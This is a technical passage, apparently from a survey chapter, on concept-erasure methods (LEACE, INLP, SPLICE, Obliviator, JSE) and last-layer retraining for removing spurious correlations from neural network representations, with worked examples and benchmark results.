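| After one round of INLP with a least-squares probe | 90.2% | 80.8% | 99.6% |
| After LEACE or mean projection | 77.8% | 55.9% | 99.8% |

The second row shows the ordinary classifier that erasure was supposed to improve. It relies on $s$, but has higher balanced accuracy and worst-group accuracy than the erased version. The erased version also still relies on $s$. Flipping $s$ with $y$ fixed moves its score by 1.8, almost as much as the 2 from flipping $y$. The eraser makes $s$ linearly unpredictable by giving the remaining feature a dependence on $s$ of the opposite sign, just large enough to cancel the information about $s$ that comes through $y$. INLP does no better, because the remaining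 feature still covaries with $s$ after one round, and a second round deletes the only dimension left.

If the developer instead estimates the covariances on data in which $y$ and $s$ are independent, the covariance between $x_1$ and $s$ is zero, the same formula deletes only $x_2$, and accuracy stays at 97.7%. The damage therefore came entirely from the data used to fit the eraser, and it grows with the correlation in those data. At a correlation of 0.5, balanced accuracy after erasure would be 90.5%. At a correlation of 1, accuracy where $y = s$ would be 50%, which is chance. The insecure-code dataset has a correlation of 1, so its developer would have to fit the eraser on other data that contain insecure code without malice or malice without insecure code. A developer who has balanced data for the task could also leave the features unchanged and retrain only the last layer on those data.

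### The same cost in real images

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the conflict in this example is general for binary tasks and concepts. They measure the association by

$$\beta = P(y = 1 \mid s = 1) - P(y = 1 \mid s = -1),$$

which is 0.9 in the example. Whenever $\beta$ isn't zero and the representation linearly guards $s$, no linear score can separate the two task classes on average and also have a mean that depends only on the task label. If the score separates the task classes by a distance $d$ within each concept group, guardedness forces the whole of one concept group to shift by $-\beta d$ relative to the other. With $d = 2$ and $\beta = 0.9$, this is the shift of 1.8 found above.

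He and colleagues tested the consequences on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the concept is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also show a pneumothorax, so $\beta$ is about 0.77 and a classifier can do well by detecting tubes. They fitted LEACE to the outputs of RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest radiographs, and trained new classifiers on the erased vectors. They report AUROC, the chance that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

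After erasure, a linear classifier's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731. As in the example, treated pneumothoraces went from being easier to detect than untreated ones to being harder. The classifier's AUROC for telling them from images with neither condition nor tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614 for treated cases, and from 0.886 to 0.808 for untreated ones. A small nonlinear network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so LEACE had evidently hidden most of the missing task information from linear classifiers without destroying it. The same was true of the concept. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker trained on the erased vectors could still tell who had a tube, with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure.

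Erasure does much less damage when the association is weaker. He and colleagues repeated the test on 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA portraits, using four general-purpose image networks. They measured the loss on comparisons between images with different values of the concept, where the theory predicts most of the damage. Even in the third of pairs with the strongest association, where $|\beta|$ averaged 0.226, this loss was only 0.031 to 0.039 for linear classifiers. A formula that uses only measurements taken before erasure explained 92 to 96% of the variation in this loss across pairs. A developer can therefore estimate the loss in advance, although the formula somewhat overestimated it for the radiographs, predicting 0.146 when the actual loss was 0.128.

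The paper also proposes a variant, TC-LEACE, which removes only the covariance between activations and concept among examples with the same task label. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ has no such covariance, so the variant would delete $x_2$ and keep all of $x_1$, even with unbalanced data. On the radiographs, it brought the linear classifier back to 0.865, and tubes were about as hard to detect among patients with the same diagnosis as after LEACE. It gives up linear guardedness, since a good diagnosis score will always carry some information about tubes. On the mostly weak associations in CelebA, the benefit was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The variant also needs training examples of every combination of task and concept. Only about 100 of the radiographs available for fitting had a tube and no pneumothorax, and the insecure-code data would have no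 examples that break the association.

### Erasing a concept the classifier never used

Kumar and colleagues prove a harsher result for INLP. Their theorem assumes that the representation splits cleanly into task features $z_m$ and concept features $z_p$. Under the conditions given earlier, a probe that maximises its margin puts some weight on $z_m$ even though $z_p$ alone predicts the concept perfectly. Three consequences follow, and the hiring example has already illustrated the first:

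- If the probe also gives weight to $z_p$, the first projection mixes task and concept features, and no later projection can separate them again.
- If the probe gives no weight to $z_p$, the first projection damages the task features and leaves the concept untouched.
- Each further projection shortens the activation vectors as long as the new probe finds a direction outside the span of the earlier ones, so enough rounds can destroy all the information.

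Kumar and colleagues ran INLP on four datasets to see whether this also happens when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". In Twitter-PAN16, the task was to decide whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept was the author's gender. In Twitter-AAE, the task was to decide whether a tweet is positive or negative, and the concept was the author's race, inferred from wording and location. In the fourth dataset, which was synthetic, the task was to detect number words in a string of random words, and the concept was the string's length, which the researchers could change by adding padding.

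They began with classifiers that had no reason to use the concept. For MultiNLI, for instance, they fine-tuned RoBERTa only on sentence pairs without negation words, so negation could not help predict the label. They then froze the network and the classifier and applied INLP, fitting its probes on data in which the task and concept labels agreed in a fraction $\kappa$ of the examples, where 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means they always agree. Removing only the concept should not have changed these classifiers' accuracy.

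On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance for every $\kappa$ except 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60% whenever there was a correlation. On the synthetic data, it eventually fell to 50% at every $\kappa$, and faster when $\kappa$ was higher. The probes' accuracy explains the damage on the real datasets. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the first probe did no better than chance, which suggests that the representation contained little about the concept. The probe's accuracy rose with $\kappa$ because it was predicting the concept from the task features, which INLP then removed. On real data, the activation vectors did not shrink all the way to zero, as the theorem allows. Kumar and colleagues suggest that some features survived because they were unrelated to the concept.

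Stopping early, when task accuracy first drops, doesn't solve the problem. When erasure stopped there on the synthetic data with $\kappa = 0.8$, changing the string's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any erasure. Retraining the classifier after each projection reduced this shift to about 10 points, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% on all three datasets reported for this version when $\kappa$ exceeded 0.8.

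INLP removed up to about 20 directions in these experiments. LEACE removes only one for a concept with two values, so it avoids the damage that builds up over repeated projections, which is a good reason to prefer it. But it doesn't prevent the damage done by the first projection, because it also treats any task feature that covaries with the concept as part of the concept.

Kumar and colleagues found adversarial removal no safer. This method trains the network, the task classifier and a concept probe together, and adjusts the network to make the probe fail. On MultiNLI it reduced reliance on negation without eliminating it, and on the Twitter datasets it made no significant difference. When they started from a clean MultiNLI classifier, it introduced reliance on negation. The probe's accuracy levelled off at a value that rose with $\kappa$. A probe could reach about the same accuracy using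 task features alone, so a developer can't tell from its accuracy whether the concept's own features are gone.

### What nonlinear erasure adds and costs

Nonlinear classifiers can still recover much of a concept from a representation that is linearly guarded. In tests by He and colleagues on CelebA, a linear attacker given new images after LEACE recovered the erased attribute with an average AUROC of only 0.538 to 0.554, but a small nonlinear network reached 0.863 to 0.903. Nonlinear layers that process the erased activations could therefore still use a spurious feature. Belrose and colleagues respond by applying LEACE at every layer in turn, but this still guarantees only linear guardedness at each one. Nonlinear erasers aim to make the representation statistically independent of the concept, so that no classifier can recover the concept.

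Obliviator, introduced by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For $n$ examples, one can estimate it as

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(K H L H),$$

where $K$ holds the similarity between each pair of activations, $L$ holds the similarity between each pair of concept labels, and $H$ subtracts the averages. With a suitable choice of similarity function, the true value is zero only if activations and concept are independent. The method alternates two steps. First it trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the HSIC with the original activations high, and with the task labels too if they are available. Then it solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the output that align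 with the information worth keeping and have no covariance with the concept. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on Bias in Bios, where the task is to identify one of 28 professions from a biography and the concept is gender, and on two Twitter tasks with race as the concept. They kept erasing until several kinds of nonlinear classifier could predict the concept only about as accurately as always guessing the majority group. No earlier method erased that much, and on a BERT language model fine-tuned for the task, the best of them left the concept 12 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance. When Obliviator used the task labels, it erased race from the Twitter data with little loss of task-relevant information, but the loss was more noticeable without them.

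In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), proposed a simpler design without task labels. An encoder $e$ turns an activation $x$ into an erased vector $z = e(x)$, and a decoder $d$ tries to reconstruct $x$ from $z$ and the concept label $c$. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - d(z_i, c_i) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, C),$$

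where $\lambda$ sets the strength of erasure. The decoder receives the concept separately, so $z$ doesn't have to contain it, but $z$ does have to contain everything else needed to rebuild the activation.

Simai and colleagues compared their method with Obliviator on Bias in Bios at similar levels of erasure. The last column shows Obliviator's profession accuracy without and then with task labels for BERT, and an approximate range across both versions for the other models.

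| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | about 56%, 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek (7 billion parameters) | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

Predicting gender with about 56% accuracy is roughly chance, so the Llama row shows incomplete erasure. One method's inventors made the comparison, but the gap between the two methods appears with all four models.

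Both methods produce a new representation, so the developer has to train a new classifier on it. The autoencoder can convert its output back into an ordinary activation, but reconstruction errors build up when a language model generates text this way. Simai and colleagues therefore keep the original activation and add only the difference between two decodings, one for each value of the concept. When they used this to steer a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model away from toxic language, the average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074. Perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, rose from 3.44 to 3.81.

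Simai and colleagues show theoretically that perfect reconstruction together with perfect independence would preserve all the information in the activation except the concept. This result assumes that the other information is independent of the concept. A spurious correlation between the concept and the task violates that assumption, since the task is part of the other information. They acknowledge that exact erasure and exact preservation are then incompatible, but report that small violations of the assumption caused only small losses in a simulation.

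Large violations can severely limit accuracy, as the two-feature example shows. Suppose that a representation contained $y$ without any noise, and that an eraser then made it fully independent of $s$. Any classifier that uses the erased version must predict $y = 1$ with the same frequency $r$ in both groups. But $y = 1$ holds for 95% of the examples with $s = 1$ and 5% of those with $s = -1$. The error rate is therefore at least $|0.95 - r|$ in the first group and $|r - 0.05|$ in the second, and their average is at least 45%. On data with the same mix as the training set, accuracy can't exceed 55%, however good the encoder. Linear erasure allowed 58% on that mix because it left some nonlinear dependence on $s$.

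When the groups are of equal size, accuracy after full erasure can't exceed $1 - |\beta|/2$. This limit qualifies a conclusion that Akbari and colleagues draw. With task labels, Obliviator erased gender from DeepSeek's activations with only a mild loss of profession accuracy, and they take this as strong evidence that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the world. A better model may well keep profession and gender in more separate directions, but it can't change how often they go together in the data. In another experiment, they skewed the Twitter sentiment data in steps, until 80% of happy tweets but only 20% of sad ones were in African-American English. Erasure reduced task accuracy more as the skew grew, which they attribute to biased estimates of HSIC. Given the limit, the loss should grow even with perfect estimates, since at the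 80% split $\beta$ is 0.6 and no classifier on a fully erased representation could exceed 70% accuracy on data with that mix.

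## Erasure that keeps the task's covariance

LEACE achieves linear guardedness with the smallest possible change to the activations. SPLICE, a method from Holstege and colleagues, also achieves it, but uses the task label as well as the concept label. It removes the activations' covariance with the concept and leaves their covariance with the task unchanged. Holstege and colleagues renamed the method SPLINCE when they published the paper at NeurIPS 2025.

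### Two constraints and one projection

Let $\Sigma_{XZ}$ hold the covariances between activations and concept, as before, and let $\Sigma_{XY}$ hold those between activations and task label. SPLICE looks for a matrix $P$ with

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}.$$

Among all matrices that satisfy both equations, it takes the one that moves the activations least in mean squared distance.

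With two-valued labels, each matrix of covariances reduces to one vector, $c$ for the concept and $t$ for the task. If the covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XX}$ is invertible, the solution is

$$r(x) = x - \frac{g^\top (x - \mu)}{g^\top c}\; c, \qquad g = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(c - k\,t), \qquad k = \frac{c^\top \Sigma_{XX}^{-1} t}{t^\top \Sigma_{XX}^{-1} t}.$$

Setting $k = 0$ gives LEACE. SPLICE also subtracts a multiple of $c$, but it adds a multiple of the task's probe to LEACE's concept probe so that the reading $g^\top x$ has no covariance with the task label. The subtraction therefore leaves the covariance between $x$ and the task label unchanged.

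For labels with more values, let $W$ be the whitening matrix that LEACE also uses. Let the columns of $U$ be an orthonormal basis for the whitened directions perpendicular to $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. Let the columns of $V$ be a basis for the directions to keep, which are those of $W\Sigma_{XY}$ and everything perpendicular to both sets of covariances. SPLICE then multiplies the centred activations by

$$P = W^{-1}\, V\,(U^\top V)^{-1}\, U^\top\, W.$$

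The middle part is an oblique projection, because the directions it keeps aren't perpendicular to the ones it removes. LEACE's projection is perpendicular in whitened space.

The formula fails if $c$ and $t$ are parallel, since no matrix can both delete a vector and preserve it. This happens when the two labels always agree, as they do in the insecure-code dataset. Otherwise, the edit grows as the two vectors get closer to parallel. If $\kappa$ is the correlation between the best linear predictions of task and concept, SPLICE's mean squared edit is LEACE's divided by $1 - \kappa^2$, and the two methods make the same edit when $\kappa = 0$.

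### The two-feature example again

In the example used above for LEACE, the components are $x_1 = y + \varepsilon_1$ and $x_2 = s + \varepsilon_2$, and the labels have a correlation of 0.9. Then $c = (0.9, 1)$ and $t = (1, 0.9)$. The measuring vector is $g = (-0.9, 1)$, with $g^\top c = 0.19$, and the erased activation is

$$r(x) = (q,\; 0.9q), \qquad q = \frac{x_1 - 0.9x_2}{0.19}.$$

LEACE leaves multiples of the same quantity, $x_1 - 0.9x_2$. SPLICE only rescales it, dividing by 0.19 to give $q$. The covariance of $q$ with $y$ is 1, the same as for $x_1$, whereas the first component after LEACE has a covariance with $y$ of only 0.13. But the division also raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.673 to 3.54. A classifier that uses the sign of $q$ is still right only 77.8% of the time on balanced data, and 55.9% of the time where $y = s$.

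SPLICE therefore restores the task's covariance but none of the lost accuracy. The signal in $q$ is about $0.53y$ where the labels agree and $10y$ where they disagree, so the 5% of examples that disagree supply half of the covariance. SPLICE also preserves the covariance of 0.9 between $x_2$ and $y$, which is entirely spurious because $x_2$ contains only $s$ and noise.

SPLICE also makes a very large edit. It moves the activations by a mean squared distance of 32.2, compared with 2.1 for LEACE. The total variance of the original activations is 2.5.

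### When the choice of eraser matters

Holstege and colleagues prove that if two linear erasers have the same kernel, meaning they send the same directions to zero, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one. This applies to LEACE and SPLICE, which both send exactly the directions in $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero.

The proof is short. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ have the same kernel. Two activations that $A$ maps to the same point differ only by something in the kernel, so $B$ also maps them to one point. There is therefore a matrix $Q$ with $B = QA$. For any classifier weights $v$ on the second representation,

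$$v^\top B x = (Q^\top v)^\top A x,$$

so the weights $Q^\top v$ produce the same scores from the first. The argument works in the other direction as well. Both representations allow the same set of scoring functions, and a strictly convex loss picks out the same scores from that set.

Regularisation breaks the equivalence because it penalises large weights, and the weights needed for a given score depend on the scale of the representation. In the two-feature example, the squared weights needed to produce a given multiple of $x_1 - 0.9x_2$ are about 85 times smaller after SPLICE than after LEACE. Because only one usable quantity is left, this changes the classifier's confidence but not its decisions. In a representation with hundreds of other components, a penalised classifier would rely more on the component that SPLICE enlarged, which could help or hurt.

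The choice also matters if the readout stays frozen. For a linear readout with weights $a$, the covariance between score and task label after erasure is $a^\top P\,\Sigma_{XY}$. SPLICE keeps this at its original value, $a^\top \Sigma_{XY}$, for any $a$. In the example, the score from the least-squares classifier fitted before erasure has a covariance with $y$ of 0.85, which SPLICE preserves and LEACE reduces to 0.06. A language model's output layer is a frozen readout that compares scores for many thousands of tokens, so a score that shrinks this much can fall below those of tokens unrelated to the task.

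### Biographies, toxicity and pronouns

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on Bias in Bios and a multilingual toxicity dataset at increasing correlations between task and concept. They report that SPLICE outperforms other erasers on Bias in Bios and removes little of the information needed for the task. The formulas imply that its advantage should grow with the correlation. In the two-feature example, LEACE keeps 71% of the first component's covariance with the task at a correlation of 0.5, but 13% at 0.9.

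The equivalence theorem implies that when the experimenter refits a linear classifier after each eraser, any advantage of SPLICE over LEACE has to come from the regularisation. Such an advantage means that a penalised classifier can use the surviving task signal more easily after SPLICE, not that SPLICE has saved information that LEACE destroyed. A developer who can tune the penalty may get much of the same benefit from LEACE.

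Tests on language models are more favourable, because the output layer usually stays unchanged. Each Winobias sentence mentions two people by occupation and then uses a pronoun, and the model must identify which person the pronoun refers to. Half the sentences fit the stereotype for the occupation and half go against it. Holstege and colleagues report better results than the baselines on Winobias as well.

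Their most revealing test uses the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Like the pronoun measurement by Limisiewicz and colleagues, it separates the effect of a noun's stereotype, which the eraser should remove, from the effect of its factual gender, which should stay. The figures are exponentiated regression coefficients, so 1 means no effect. SAL is an older eraser that removes the concept's covariance directions by orthogonal projection.

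| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | Factual gender | Factual gender, natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.59 | 15.71 | 2.75 |
| After SAL | about 0.8 | 5.90 | 1.77 |
| After LEACE | about 0.8 | 12.14 | 2.50 |
| After SPLICE | about 0.8 | 24.27 | 3.19 |

All three methods remove the stereotype effect and even reverse it slightly. SAL also loses much of the effect of factual gender. The stated purpose is to preserve that effect, and LEACE stays closer to the original model than SPLICE does. On the regression's logarithmic scale, LEACE's effect is 0.26 below the original and SPLICE's is 0.43 above it.

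The overshoot probably follows from what SPLICE preserves. A regression coefficient measures the effect of factual gender with stereotype held fixed, while a covariance doesn't hold anything fixed. Suppose that the two ratings are standardised and have a positive correlation $\rho$, and that the model's score has covariance $a$ with factual gender and $b$ with stereotype. The coefficients are

$$\beta_{\text{fact}} = \frac{a - \rho b}{1 - \rho^2}, \qquad \beta_{\text{stereo}} = \frac{b - \rho a}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

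SPLICE sets $b$ to zero and keeps $a$. The factual coefficient then rises, and the stereotype coefficient becomes negative, so its exponentiated value is below 1. The table shows both changes. This is a simplified model of what happens inside Llama, but it shows that preserving the covariance exactly can change behaviour.

Whether the change is welcome depends on the use. A translation model loses nothing by relying more on the gender in "waitress". But the edit fails a developer who wanted the model's handling of factual gender to stay the same, and a coefficient of 24.27 shouldn't count as more than full preservation. Measuring how often each edited model picks the right pronoun for nouns that specify gender would help, since the original model may already have been right nearly every time.

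### Failures in middle layers

SPLICE is less reliable away from the network's final layers. Holstege and colleagues report failures when applying it in the middle layers of language models. Preserving the covariance between activations and the task gives a guarantee only for a linear readout, and the layers after a middle layer are nonlinear and respond to the whole activation vector.

The size of the edit is a likely cause. When the predictions of task and concept are highly correlated, dividing by $1 - \kappa^2$ can push activations far from anything the later layers received in training. A developer can compute $\kappa$ beforehand and avoid SPLICE at layers where $\kappa$ is close to 1.

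*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) introduces an erasure method that addresses this concern. It assumes that natural activations lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension than the full space, and that an edit does less damage to other information if it stays on that surface. The method trains a nonlinear probe for the concept and uses the probe's gradient to find the direction that would weaken its prediction. It then finds each activation's nearest neighbours among unedited activations and keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the main directions in which those neighbours vary. It limits each step to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbours, and repeats the process with new probes.

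MANCE needs no task label. Avitan and colleagues point out that the other concepts in a representation are usually unknown, so it is hard to specify them as constraints the way SPLICE does. In 119 text and image settings, they found that adding MANCE to earlier erasers removed more of the target concept with little harm to other concepts. Their strongest variant, which runs LEACE and another linear step first, beat Obliviator when both were held to the same maximum loss of accuracy on control concepts.

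This may not help much when the spurious correlation is strong, because the unedited activations contain the correlation too. In the two-feature example, the direction in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together has about six times the variance of the direction in which one rises as the other falls. A rule that favours the directions in which unedited activations vary could therefore favour edits that change the task and the concept together.

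### Sparing the task by giving up guardedness

An eraser that deletes $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone would solve the two-feature example. Neither LEACE nor SPLICE can produce this eraser from the correlated data, because $x_1$ on its own still predicts $s$. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) had earlier dropped the guardedness requirement in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. Their method, JSE, assumes that the task and the concept occupy perpendicular subspaces and estimates both at once.

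JSE first fits two logistic regressions to the activations, one for the concept label and one for the task label, minimising the sum of their losses while keeping the two weight vectors perpendicular. In the two-feature example, with least-squares fits in place of logistic ones, the best perpendicular pair is exactly $x_2$ for the concept and $x_1$ for the task. An unconstrained concept probe would tilt towards $x_1$. Under the constraint, that tilt would also turn the task vector away from $x_2$, which would worsen the task fit more than it improved the concept fit.

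In practice, subspaces usually have several dimensions, so the first concept vector may still contain some task information. JSE therefore projects out the task vector, refits both regressions, and repeats until no task direction remains. The concept vector from the last fit is then perpendicular to the whole estimated task subspace. JSE removes this vector from the activations and repeats the whole procedure to find the next concept vector.

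JSE counts a direction as part of the concept only if it passes two statistical tests: it must predict the concept label better than always guessing the majority class, and better than it predicts the task label. INLP uses only the first test, which a pure task direction easily passes on correlated data. With the second test, JSE would stop after deleting $x_2$, since $x_1$ predicts $y$ better than $s$. Accuracy would stay at 97.7% in every group. But a probe on the remaining component would still predict $s$ correctly 93% of the time on data with the original mix, so JSE is unsuitable for hiding the concept.

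Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, and a BERT language model on MultiNLI sentence pairs with added exclamation marks. They also simulated activations with one task feature and one spurious feature. After applying each eraser, they trained a new linear classifier and tested it on data without the spurious correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy at the strongest correlation they tried. At that setting, task and concept labels agreed in 90% of the training examples, except in the simulation, where the two features had a correlation of 0.9.

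| Dataset | No erasure | INLP | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.4% | 71.8% | 61.1% | 87.8% |
| CelebA | 55.3% | 57.4% | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| MultiNLI | 49.7% | 48.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% |
| Simulation | 68.4% | 47.1% | 51.0% | 80.3% |

On Waterbirds, JSE did about as well at 90% agreement as on balanced data, where all four columns lie between 87% and 88%. LEACE did worse than no erasure, in the way the two-feature example predicts. It scored 61.1% and 78.6% on the common combinations of bird and background, but 91.1% and 95.4% on the rare ones. The equivalence theorem implies that SPLICE would have done no better here with an unregularised classifier.

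MultiNLI is the exception. LEACE had higher worst-group accuracy there, and both methods had an average accuracy of about 80%. After JSE, the classifier was still more accurate on the common combinations (93.9% and 88.2%) than on the rare ones (74.0% and 63.4%), so it was still using the exclamation marks. After LEACE, it was more accurate on the rare combinations instead. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the two concepts overlap in BERT's activations, which would violate the assumption that their subspaces are perpendicular.

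In a second MultiNLI experiment, Holstege and colleagues tested whether erasure removes task-relevant information. They fine-tuned BERT only on pairs without exclamation marks, so that it would not learn to use them, and then applied each eraser. JSE caused no loss of accuracy. The other methods removed more task-relevant information as the correlation in their fitting data rose, much as Kumar and colleagues had found for INLP.

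JSE's assumption that the subspaces are perpendicular can't be checked directly in a real network. In the simulation, where the true directions are known, Holstege and colleagues set them 75 degrees apart. JSE then removed a little task information and left a little concept information, but still outperformed the other erasers. Small samples were a bigger problem, because with few examples and a strong correlation, JSE can find a perpendicular pair that fits the training data well but doesn't match the true directions. INLP instead gets worse with more data, since a larger sample makes it more likely to detect that a task direction predicts the concept.

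JSE also needs a task label and a concept label for every training example. Its tests average over all four combinations of these labels, so each combination must have at least one example.

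## Keeping the features and changing what reads them

The erasers described so far edit a network's activations so that a classifier can't use the concept. A developer can instead leave the activations alone and change the classifier. This works only if the network still encodes what the task needs after fine-tuning on biased data. A network that classifies birds by their backgrounds may have stopped encoding the birds, or it may encode them well but give the background too much weight in its final decision.

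### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which separates these two cases. The developer fine-tunes a network on the biased data as usual, discards its last layer and freezes the rest. The developer then trains a new last layer, a linear classifier, on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group.

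*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning has a worst-group accuracy of 75.3% on Waterbirds and 48.8% on CelebA, while DFR reaches 92.9% and 88.3%.

The new layer can only take weighted sums of the frozen features, so it can't detect a bird's shape if the earlier layers haven't done so. High accuracy on new images from the rarest groups therefore shows that the features already contained enough information to tell the birds apart on either background, and that the original last layer used it badly. High accuracy on the retraining images would prove little, because a classifier with 2,048 inputs can fit a few hundred images by chance.

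The two-feature example used for LEACE shows the same thing. The least-squares classifier fitted on the biased data uses both the task feature $x_1$ and the spurious feature $x_2$, and is 80.8% accurate in its worst groups. When it is refitted on balanced data, as in DFR, it puts all its weight on $x_1$ and is 97.7% accurate in every group. DFR doesn't change $x_2$, so a probe can still read $s$ from it with 97.7% accuracy.

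In the same comparison, DFR lowers average accuracy from 99.7% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.9% to 91.3% on CelebA. (The 99.7% is suspiciously high, since it leaves room for almost no errors outside the worst group.) But DFR doesn't change the features, so it can't have removed any task information from them. The old classifier did better on common combinations because the background helps prediction there, and the new classifier doesn't use it.

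The source of the surviving task signal is less clear. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to compare the features that different training methods produce. Features from ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as those from methods designed for robustness, while the choice of architecture and pretraining made a large difference. Results without pretraining are consistent with this. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a smaller network on Waterbirds from random weights and measured accuracy on the images that break the correlation. Ordinary training scored 67.4%, and DFR raised this only to 73.3%. The network and the measure both differ from those used for the 92.9% result, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Still, it suggests that much of what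 DFR recovers from a pretrained network is information about birds that the network learned before fine-tuning and retained through it.

DFR also may not remove all the reliance on spurious features. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined DFR on medical data as well, and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but "remains susceptible to spurious correlations". Both can be true because a classifier can respond to the background without often changing its decision as a result. Some reliance can remain because the background will still predict the label slightly by chance in a small balanced sample.

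The balanced sample is also the main practical obstacle, because it needs examples of every combination and the insecure-code dataset can't supply them. A language model that writes code also has no separate task classifier at the end to replace, because it uses the same output layer to score tokens for every task.

### Whitening before the readout

If a developer has no group labels, the readout has to train on the biased data, so it matters a great deal which features it relies on. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that an ordinary linear readout relies more on features with large variance, and that spurious features often have large variance.

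The preference comes from the penalty on squared weights, which falls less heavily on features with a large variance because they need smaller weights for the same effect. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the activations along their $j$-th principal direction, and let $v_j$ be the effect on the score of moving one standard deviation along it. With penalty strength $\tau$, the penalty is

$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

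If one direction has 25 times the variance of another, its penalty is one twenty-fifth as large for the same effect. Setting $\tau$ to zero doesn't help if some linear classifier fits all the training data, because gradient descent then tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Whitening, which is also a step in LEACE, makes all the variances equal, so the penalty becomes $\tau \sum_j v_j^2$, which weights all directions equally.

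Whitening removes no information, because a linear map can undo it. By the equivalence theorem proved for SPLICE, it couldn't change a classifier fitted without any preference for small weights. It only changes which of the available features the readout uses, so it targets the readout's reliance on the concept and leaves the concept as easy to predict as before.

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and a BERT model on MultiNLI, where the spurious feature was the presence of negation words. They fitted a penalised linear classifier to the final features, using the biased training data and no group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation, which scales each feature separately but leaves the correlations between features. Whitening also helped significantly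 on CelebA. On both image datasets, accuracy averaged equally over the groups rose too, so losses in other groups did not offset the worst group's gain.

On MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues explain this by measuring how "simple" each classifier is, meaning how much variance the activations have along its weight vector $w$:

$$\frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w}{w^\top w},$$

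where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Whitening made the classifier less simple on all three datasets, as intended. It improved the worst group only where the simple features were also the spurious ones. Negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and the task may need them. If the spurious feature were subtle and the task feature prominent, whitening could do harm.

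There is a second limit that has nothing to do with variance. Holstege and colleagues study a model with a task feature and a spurious feature like those in the two-feature example, except that the spurious one is scaled up by a factor $\gamma$ and there are many pure noise features. They derive the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ that a whitened classifier gives to the task feature and the spurious feature when data and noise features are both plentiful:

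$$w_c = \frac{\zeta - \rho^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad \gamma\, w_s = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad \zeta = 1 + \sigma^2.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the labels and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each of the two features. The scale $\gamma$ does not change the effect of the spurious feature, $\gamma w_s$, which is the purpose of whitening. In their simulation, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, so the task feature has an effect of 0.97 and the spurious feature 0.02, and the classifier barely uses the spurious feature. With the values from the two-feature example, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the effects are 0.58 and 0.30. These are the weights of the least-squares classifier that was right only 80.8% of the time in its worst groups. When the task feature is noisy, the spurious feature improves predictions on the training data, and whitening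 does not stop the classifier from using it.

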